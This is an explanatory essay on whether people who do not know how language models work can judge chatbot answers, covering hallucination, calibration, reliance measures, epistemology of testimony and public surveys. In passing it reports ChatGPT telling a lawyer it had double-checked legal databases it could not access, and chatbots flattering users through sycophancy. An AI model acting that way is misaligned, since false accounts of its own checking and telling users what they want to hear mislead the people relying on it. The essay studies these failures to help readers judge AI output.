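# Can people who do not understand how language models work reliably judge their outputs?

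## What it means to understand a language model and to judge its answers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. At the start of 2026, almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Few of those users build or study such systems, but all of them have to decide whether to believe the answers they get. It is an open question how much knowing how the models work would help them decide. Part of the difficulty is that "understand" and "judge" can each mean several things.

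### How a model comes to answer

Building a language model begins with pre-training. Developers gather text, mostly from the internet, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Large models can train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, according to Aalto University's course page *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*. For each stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that this token would get a slightly higher probability. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Any grammar or facts the weights hold are there because they improved the predictions, not because someone entered them by hand.

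The result is a base model, which only continues text. An explainer from the University of New Mexico illustrates this by giving the same message, from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants advice, to a base model and to a version of that model with further training. The base model continues the text as it would any other document, because nothing marks the message as one side of a conversation.

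In post-training, developers first continue training the model on demonstrations, which pair requests with good replies. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and does most of the scoring. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result can replace the human rating.

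To answer a question, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if the date was known. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

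Current products add two things to this loop. Reasoning models generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. The chatbot also connects the model to tools such as web search, whose results are added to the model's input and so affect the tokens that follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, still lists pre-training and reinforcement learning as ingredients, and prominently features browsing and computer use among the model's abilities. Models still make false claims when they can search. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart, puts the share of incorrect claims in real conversations with search switched on at 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o.

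### Why a false answer can read as well as a true one

Researchers call a fluent but false or made-up statement a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pre-training, and comparing spelling with birthdays illustrates their argument. A large network nearly always spells correctly because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. But a little-known person's birthday can't be inferred from anything else in the text. The network can learn only how sentences about birthdays look, so it writes a well-formed sentence with an arbitrary date.

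The formal version starts from an easier task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half of the statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter, by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ,

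where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated and is small after pre-training. For birthdays the middle term is tiny as well, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So where sorting is hopeless, generation must go wrong too. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in that text is true.

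The proof does not depend on the model producing one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. "It's only autocomplete" is therefore a poor explanation of hallucination, even though it describes pre-training reasonably well.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to output "I don't know", and several techniques do reduce hallucinations. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning for high scores favours guessing. Human ratings have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how the reward model trained on their ratings learns that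 preference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 were better calibrated before its training on human feedback than after.

The reader thus loses the cues that give away a person who is bluffing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models attach citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing to fabricated content as readily as to fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek and Meta's Llama gave different titles, from Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. All three titles sound like theses in his field, but all the titles and years are wrong.

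### Four kinds of knowledge

Someone could come to doubt one of those invented titles in four ways, and only one requires any idea of how the model works.

Mechanism knowledge means knowing how a language model is trained and produces text. A person who has it can reason that few web pages repeat the title of a dissertation, so the model had little to learn from and is likely to invent a plausible title. Failure knowledge means knowing which kinds of question a given model tends to get wrong. A librarian who has spent a year watching a chatbot make up references has it, but may not know why the chatbot does this. Subject knowledge means knowing the field. A computer scientist who has read Kalai's thesis will notice at once if the model gets its title wrong. Access to a check means having a way to verify the answer. Anybody who can open the university library's catalogue can check the title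 in a minute, just as a programmer can check code by running a test.

Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), represent a user's knowledge of an AI's failures as a function that labels each possible input "true" or "false", according to whether the user trusts the AI to get that input right. A perfect function would let the person and the AI reach their best possible joint performance, even though it contains no information about how the AI works. This knowledge may become outdated when the developer updates the system, whereas the outline of how it is trained stays much the same.

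Work on older, narrower AI systems suggests that people often know neither how a system works nor what errors it makes. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports on users who classified videos of blood vessels as flowing or stalled with an AI assistant's help. When asked whether they understood how the assistant decided, 72% disagreed or were unsure, and the share was the same when they were asked whether they knew what errors it made. Most thought it erred equally in both directions, including users whose version did not. But people can be told directly about a system's errors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) describes experiments with 225 people in which short notes on how a model performed for particular groups of cases significantly improved joint results, even though the notes did not explain how the model worked inside.

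*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews many experiments in which explanations attached to individual answers rarely helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, even though such explanations seem to offer some knowledge of how the system works. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) conclude in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that a good aid should help users verify a recommendation, which does not require full transparency.

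People can also understand the mechanism in more or less detail. The outline given above fits every current chatbot, and a patient reader can learn it in an afternoon. Engineering detail includes how a company filtered its data, what its raters rewarded, and how the software splits text into tokens. It sometimes explains a failure that the outline doesn't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it always answered 2 or 3. The network receives the word as a few chunks rather than eight letters, which makes the letters harder to count. For leading models, much of this detail is a trade secret. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes the training material in general terms, as diverse datasets that include publicly available information from the internet.

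The deepest level of understanding is knowing what happens inside a particular network when it produces a particular answer. Developers also lack much of this knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". Nobody could judge an answer if doing so required this level of understanding.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. For example, a person who reports 75% confidence over many answers is well calibrated if 75% of them are correct (*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, 2025). The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To calculate it, researchers group the judgements by stated confidence, measure the gap between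 average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more judgements.

Discrimination, which psychologists also call sensitivity, is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, case by case. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The internal probabilities of three language models scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Chatbots do not normally display these probabilities, so their users get less warning of wrong answers than the probabilities could provide.

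A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical participant who is 99% confident in wrong answers and 100% confident in right ones. This participant has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration.

The opposite case matters more for chatbots. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right and two users each accept 80 answers. User A chooses at random, so on average accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and feels 80% sure of every answer. User B accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and feels 95% sure of those and 20% sure of the rest. Both users are perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 80%. But only B can tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.875 against A's 0.5, if ties count as half. A survey that asked each of them how far they trust chatbots would find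 no difference.

It helps to add a user C, who accepts everything.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 64 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 68 | 92 | 80 |

C does better than A. This is a problem for teaching caution, because a general warning that chatbots make things up could turn a C into an A and result in twelve fewer correct decisions. With a model that is right 80% of the time, indiscriminate doubt is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true in medicine or law.

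### Overreliance and the two reliance rates

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. Overreliance is accepting incorrect outputs, as A does 16 times, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. Someone short of time, for example, may act on an answer without much believing it. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence.

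A single score for appropriate reliance can hide what the table shows. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants who received wrong advice overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The participants had moved from A towards C, with no evidence of movement towards B.

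To get at discrimination, many trials have people answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. The first answer matters because it separates those who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this design in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out case by case:

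- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person adopted it.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person resisted it.

If someone was wrong 40 times when the advice was right, and switched to the advice in 30 of those cases, their relative AI reliance is 75%. If they were right 10 times when the advice was wrong, and kept their own answer in 4 of those cases, their relative self-reliance is 40%. Bo and colleagues turn a similar pair of rates into one number by dividing the rate of adopting good advice by the rate of adopting bad advice. This person adopted bad advice 60% of the time, so the ratio is 75% over 60%, or 1.25. A ratio of 1 means that the quality of the advice made no difference to whether the person adopted it. Over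 the hundred answers, the ratio is 1 for user A and 4.75 for user B.

Figures from different trials are not always comparable, because researchers define overreliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used Schemmer's approach and ten used an older one based only on the final decision. When a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong, the older approach counts this as overreliance. Schemmer's excludes the case because the person had no right answer to abandon. Bo and colleagues count it if the person switched to the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about people with subject knowledge.

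All these measures require advice that is clearly right or wrong and a moment when the person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues object that ordinary chatbot use often has neither. A reply may contain correct facts but faulty reasoning, a user may accept only part of it, and influence can build up over many turns. For advice about a career or a marriage, there may be no correct answer, so they propose checking instead whether the person reached their goal, which can take weeks to find out.

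## Arguments for and against needing to know the mechanism

Learning how language models work could make a user more doubtful of every answer or better at picking out the wrong ones. Philosophers argued about a version of this problem long before chatbots, because everybody depends on doctors, mechanics and scientists whose reasoning they cannot follow. They disagree about how much a listener has to know about a source before it is reasonable to believe it.

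### The case for

People who know a subject tend to talk about it well. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, explains this link using the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do its work. Someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually learns some physics along the way, so a reader can treat the right vocabulary as a sign of knowledge. This link does not hold for language models, because their training gives them an expert's style even on points where it has not taught them the facts. Researchers have tested how strongly such signs sway ordinary users, but the argument requires only that people read a chatbot's answer roughly as they would read a colleague's.

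Human experts also tend to give some warning when a question is beyond their expertise. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems "do not exhibit hesitation, self-doubt, or accessible reasoning processes". This is only partly true of chatbots, which can write "I'm not sure" and now often display intermediate steps. But training shapes those words too, and Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a displayed chain of thought may be a plausible explanation for an output that was already determined.

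*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives an example of why it can matter how a speaker arrives at a claim. You are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. His descriptions haven't changed, but you have lost your reason to believe them. Learning that a chatbot without web search produced a dissertation title from patterns in other titles is a little like seeing the blindfold. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* makes a similar point about doctors, who patients assume have learned from handling bodies as well as from reading.

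Some philosophers deny that people can learn from a chatbot through "testimony", their term for learning from what others say. They usually require the speaker to be competent and sincere. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be sincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action for which the speaker must answer, and nobody can hold a machine to account. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* adds the practical worry that people find most of each other's statements hard to verify, so communication depends on hearing them as assertions.

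Yet people treat chatbots as informants, according to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026). They argue with chatbots and cite them in discussions, and the design encourages this with first-person language, apologies and corrections. Researchers and developers may be able to treat every output as data to verify, but other users would have to resist the design. Part of the evidence is an invitation to readers to examine their own habits, which can't show how many people treat chatbots this way.

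If this argument is right, people who know how language models work should be less swayed by a polished answer, but that needs to be tested by experiment. One line in an optical illusion still looks longer to people who know that both are equal, and fluent prose may likewise still seem reliable to people who know how a model produces it.

### The case against

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. He gives examples from his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B has not done the research, could never do it, and would not understand the results. Otherwise, in his view, most beliefs in any complex culture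 would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

Hardwig's patient lacks subject knowledge, but the argument extends to mechanism knowledge. Patients cannot explain how a doctor's brain arrives at a diagnosis, and nobody expects them to. People also don't need to understand the instruments they use. For example, Magnus, who is wary of chatbots, believes an online shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock. A little knowledge can even make people's judgments worse. Hardwig thinks that a patient should not read up on an illness and then diagnose himself. Similarly, a user might hear that chatbots "only predict the next word", conclude that they can't do mathematics, and reject correct solutions.

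The analogy with doctors can fail because Hardwig requires a person who defers to an expert to have a reason to think that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. The chain of people relying on one another must also end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot invents a birthday, there has been no inquiry and nobody in the chain has the evidence, but when it searches the web and links to a page, the chain may end with the page's author. Hardwig's argument therefore permits users to defer to a chatbot only when they have some reason to think that its answer is based on evidence.

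That reason could come from performance. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, start from Hardwig's observation that everyone depends on others for knowledge. They would base trust in AI on demonstrated competence, claims that others can prove wrong, and conduct such as honesty about limits. They think a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth if it tracks truth reliably. They also want schools to teach more about how these systems work internally and how to question their outputs.

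Lange gives four grounds for withholding deference from a system that usually outperforms its user:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has information that the system probably did not consider.

The first two call for knowledge of models' failures, the third for a second source, and the fourth for knowledge of the subject or the situation, so none requires knowing the mechanism. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also ties a technology's legitimate authority to understanding what it can and cannot do. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) objects that accurate prediction does not make a system a genuine expert. This bears on whether anyone has a duty to defer to the system, but a user who doesn't consider a chatbot an expert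 may still want to know whether its answer is right.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered another reason to think that people don't need to know the mechanism. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you work from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer usually does best to ignore the circuits and take the intentional stance, assuming that the computer wants to win and looking for its best move.

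The intentional stance, which here means treating a chatbot as an honest and knowledgeable adviser, works well until the answer is wrong. Such an adviser would admit to not knowing a stranger's birthday. The design stance gives a better prediction in this case, because a system designed to continue text plausibly will probably produce a plausible date. Dennett's scheme therefore gives users more reason to ignore the circuits than to ignore the general design. Researchers have since based a teaching experiment on his three stances. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) proposes that philosophers compromise by modelling an AI system as if it were a human testifier while keeping track of where the comparison fails. A user who did the same would need to know where it fails, but not necessarily why.

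### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A chatbot user often has only one source to assess, but the same kinds of evidence apply.

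A novice who can follow an argument and check its premises can judge it directly, whether a person or a model wrote it. More often the novice can't follow the argument and has to judge by how the debate goes. An expert who rebuts every objection while a rival leaves some unanswered probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Training on human ratings creates something like that market. A chatbot can produce a smooth reply to any objection, so this indirect evidence is very weak. Magnus recalls a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked legal databases, though it had no access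 to any.

Agreement between sources is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Asking a second follower adds no evidence, even if the guru is usually right. A second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman calls a source that fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector". Suppose one chatbot's answer has an 80% chance of being right. If a second chatbot would agree with 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance to 92%. If it would also agree with 90% of wrong answers, the chance stays at 80%. Knowing the mechanism helps here, because someone who knows that developers train rival models on overlapping text from the internet has reason to expect shared mistakes.

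Magnus concludes that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one once. That seems right when the answers agree, but too pessimistic when they differ. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, at least two had to be wrong, and a user could see this without knowing the right date. Comparing answers does not reveal errors that a model repeats every time.

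A human expert's credentials show that established experts found the person competent in the methods and basic facts of a field. The nearest equivalent for a model is a published test result. But a model's competence may not extend across a field as a person's usually does. Magnus objects to quoting a single accuracy rate for chatbots, because accuracy varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers change their models between sessions. Test results are still evidence if they cover the version someone is using and the kind of question they are asking.

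Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs to show that interests matter. In that study, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange counts freedom from social and economic pressure as a possible advantage of AI systems over human experts. Chatbots have no financial interests of their own, but their developers do, and training on approval can push a model towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A chatbot that endorses whatever its user proposes is a non-discriminating reflector of the user, so its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. A user does better to ask the question without revealing a preferred answer.

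Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them even if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones at first, because many claims that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, almost nobody could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car runs after the repair. If someone is repeatedly right on such questions, a novice can infer that they have some special way of knowing, even without knowing what it is. This is the strongest support in Goldman's account for the case against needing to know the mechanism.

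A chatbot that answers one question well may still get the next one wrong. Magnus tested ChatGPT 3.5 on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When he asked about the thesis directly, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, and then about the thesis, it produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. Its account of inductive risk could be quite good, so a reader who tested it on that topic would have trusted it too much on the thesis.

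Magnus observes that it would be a coincidence if a human source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's own knowledge ends. It may be less of a coincidence with a chatbot, because topics that many people know about are also common in its training text. Users therefore tend to test a chatbot on the topics it handles best.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices would need expertise to use Goldman's criteria well enough to resolve their doubts. This objection to the whole approach is strongest for arguments and credentials. It is weaker when the result becomes clear to everyone, as with the repaired car or a program that runs.

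### Correcting trust and sorting answers

Goldman's test for agreement is an application of Bayes' rule, which can also settle part of the dispute about mechanism knowledge. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after seeing a cue = odds before × (how often the cue appears among right answers ÷ how often it appears among wrong ones).

Understanding that a chatbot "predicts the next word", however well, can't help someone tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it produces both that way. Suppose that 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right. Each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and knowing how the chatbot produced it doesn't change that chance if it produced all 100 the same way.

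Knowing even the bare outline of how a language model works can help users correct their overall trust. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. A user who assumes that confident wording is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, which might be reasonable for a colleague, raises those odds to 12 to 1, or 92%, after reading a confident answer. If the chatbot's wording is equally confident either way, the correct figure is still 80%, and a user who knows why the wording is uninformative can drop the adjustment. When every answer sounds equally sure, this improves calibration but doesn't change discrimination. If some answers sound surer than others for reasons unrelated to their truth, ignoring the wording improves discrimination too, because it removes noise from the user's judgement. This is probably the best argument that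 even the bare outline can help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it depends on their being able to ignore the wording once they know they should.

However, users cannot tell how often a model is right from an outline of how it works. A model that is right half the time and one that is right 99 times in 100 may both predict the next token. Users need test results or experience to learn which one they have.

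A cue helps separate right answers from wrong ones only if it is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that an exact quotation with no source appears in 8 of the right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. The cue is then three times as common among wrong answers, and an answer that contains it has a 57% chance of being right, down from 80%. Checking the 14 answers with the cue would catch 6 errors, whereas checking 14 at random would catch about 3. An answer with the cue is still more likely right than wrong, so the cue is a better reason for checking than for rejecting. If checking is impossible, rejection makes sense only when accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a third times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

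Cues can also overlap. A second, independent cue of the same strength would bring the odds down to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. But if the second cue always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence, for the same reason that the guru's second follower adds none.

### Cues that come from knowing the mechanism

Knowing more than the basics of how language models work does give users some useful cues for judging outputs. However, users who know nothing about training can learn most of these cues by keeping track of a model's mistakes.

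| Cue that an answer may be wrong | Why the mechanism suggests it | Can experience teach it? | With current chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns a little-discussed fact | The training text held few examples | Yes, after a few checked errors | Weaker with web search, still useful without it |
| It gives an exact quotation or reference without a source | The network rebuilds the wording from its weights instead of copying a document | Yes | Weaker where there is a link, but someone has to open it |
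| It concerns a recent event | The training text ends at some date | Yes, quickly | Much weaker with web search |
| It depends on counting or rearranging letters | The network receives tokens, not letters | Yes, though the pattern may look arbitrary | Weaker, since models can spell a word out or run code |
| It changes when the user asks again | The software draws tokens at random, so details the network has not learned tend to vary | Yes, if users think of asking twice | Still useful, but misses consistent errors |
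| It agrees with an opinion that the user has stated | Human raters may reward agreement | With difficulty | Bell still counts sycophancy among the reasons for caution in 2026 |

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is hard to learn about from experience because people seldom check an answer that confirms what they already thought. Knowing the mechanism may help. Someone who understands why a chatbot invents birthdays can also expect errors about minor court rulings before seeing one, while a user who relies on experience may have to make each mistake separately. Someone who knows that search results become part of the model's input can see why an answer about a rare fact is less worrying when the chatbot has found a page about it.

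However, understanding the mechanism does not show how much each cue raises the chance of error. It gives reason to expect that unsourced quotations are wrong more often, but only counting the errors can show whether they are wrong three times as often or hardly more often.

Reasoning from the mechanism can also mislead. Magnus argues that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world, so it can never be an authority, and that genuine citations require a different kind of operation, looking up records. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but chatbots can now look up records through web search. A study that Magnus himself discusses poses a difficulty for his broader claim. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT network only on written records of Othello games and found evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that their network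 saw only games, whereas a chatbot's training mixes games with every other kind of text. Even so, knowing the training task was not enough to tell what the network had learned, and Li's team had to examine the network to find out.

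## Surveys of what the public believes about chatbots

Most Americans have a wrong idea of what a chatbot does, at least when a survey makes them choose from a list. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, surveyed people on what happens when they ask a chatbot a question. Forty-five percent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows prewritten responses. At most 34% gave the correct answer, that it predicts text from patterns it learned in training.

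Such percentages mix beliefs with guesses. People who have never thought about the question may still tick an option, and a database is a natural guess for anyone who has used a search engine. Suppose 40 of every 100 people answer a four-option question at random. Each option then gets about 10 guesses, so if 45% choose an option, about 35 of the 100 believe it, and if 21% choose it, about 11 do. The correct option also gets about 10 guesses, so multiple-choice questions can make people look better informed than they are.

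Open questions avoid this problem but are harder to mark. *Using large language models to support pre-service teachers mathematical reasoning* asked trainee teachers to describe briefly how they thought ChatGPT works. Sixty-six wrote that it uses data from the internet, and some compared it to a search engine. "Data from the internet" could describe either the training text or web search results, so the answer doesn't show which one a trainee meant.

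Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, surveyed representative samples of about 1,000 Germans in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and in July 2023, shortly after its release. In both surveys, respondents knew little about how automated text generation works, where its data come from and who is responsible for the result.

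### How wrong "database" is when chatbots can search

A chatbot without web search does not look up its answers in a database, and the difference matters most when a fact is missing. A database with no entry for Adam Kalai's birthday would return nothing, but DeepSeek-V3 returned three different dates. Someone who thinks a chatbot works like a database therefore has a reason to take any specific answer as a sign that an entry exists.

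The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers is closer to the truth when the chatbot can search the web. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out, then asked them where the answers had come from. The most common view was that Copilot runs a web search and summarises what it finds. Seymour and colleagues call this "surprisingly close" to how it works, since Copilot bases its answers on Bing search results.

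The students were less sure about the details. They widely agreed that Copilot chooses information by popularity, but some meant a page's search ranking, some the number of clicks, and some how often a claim appears across the sources. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources had not changed, but the answer may differ because the model samples tokens randomly. They often blamed their own wording when Copilot failed to find what they wanted.

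People who think of a chatbot as a search engine may also overlook that the model composes new text from the pages it finds, and can misreport a page or cite the wrong one. One student asked a chatbot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a cited link reliable because it seemed to come from a National Health Service trust. The link led to a training course, named after sage and thyme, on how to talk to people in distress. The student noticed this only after the interviewer asked what the page was about, and still thought the health claims were correct because they sounded logical.

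The students usually did not open the links, because seeing a citation was enough for them. When they wanted to check something important, many said they would use a search engine, often the same kind of source they believed Copilot had used. This check is better than Seymour and colleagues suggest, because a search can catch an error the model introduced while summarising, though not one that was already on the web pages.

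These were 20 students, 17 of them women, with an average age of 25, so they do not represent the public. But they show that people can have a roughly correct idea of how a chatbot works and still check its answers carelessly. Conversely, one of the 45% in the Searchlight survey might check every important answer because databases can be out of date. Asking people how a chatbot works therefore cannot establish which of its answers they would believe.

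### Claimed knowledge and tested knowledge

People may also misjudge how much they know about AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Participants rated their own knowledge and then took a 16-item test. Each item named an ability, such as translating correctly or feeling genuine emotions, and participants said whether AI already had it, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it. On this test, 24% got 12 or more right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Just under half correctly assessed AI's ability to deceive people.

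Participants' ratings of their own knowledge were a poor guide to their scores. Among high scorers, 45% claimed a basic understanding and 35% a working knowledge, so at most 20% could have claimed advanced or expert knowledge. Among low scorers, 35% claimed a basic understanding, 24% a working knowledge and 13% none, so up to 28% could have done so. The two groups used AI about equally often, except that low scorers were more likely never to have tried it. Other researchers, however, have linked lower AI literacy to greater willingness to use AI.

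People who claimed expertise shared some opinions with low scorers. The survey asked whether AI that matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks would be developed or prevented.

| | Expect such AI to be prevented | Support unrestricted development |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 8% | below 39% |
| Low scorers | 26% | 39% |
| People claiming advanced or expert knowledge | 25% | 46% |

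The self-declared experts were not necessarily ignorant. Opinions about regulation can't be marked right or wrong, and 52% of the people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, perhaps because they knew more or because their jobs depended on it. Careless participants could also produce the same pattern, since someone who ticks the top box throughout will claim expertise, support most proposals and do badly on a test. The test covered what AI can do rather than how it works, so a person could get all 16 items right without having heard of next-token prediction. Some of the right answers will also change as AI improves.

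Psychologists have studied a similar gap between perceived and actual understanding since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), their participants thought they knew how things like bicycles and zips work, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail.

*Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the usual procedure. Participants first see explanations of how a crossbow works that illustrate low (1), medium (4) and high (7) levels of understanding. They use this scale to rate how well they understand a list of other things. Then they write a step-by-step explanation of one item and rate their understanding of it again. The drop in their rating measures the illusion.

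Trying to explain something may make people more modest about their knowledge in general. In three experiments reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, then claimed to know less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A drop after explaining ChatGPT may therefore be weak evidence that someone had been wrong about how well they understood ChatGPT in particular.

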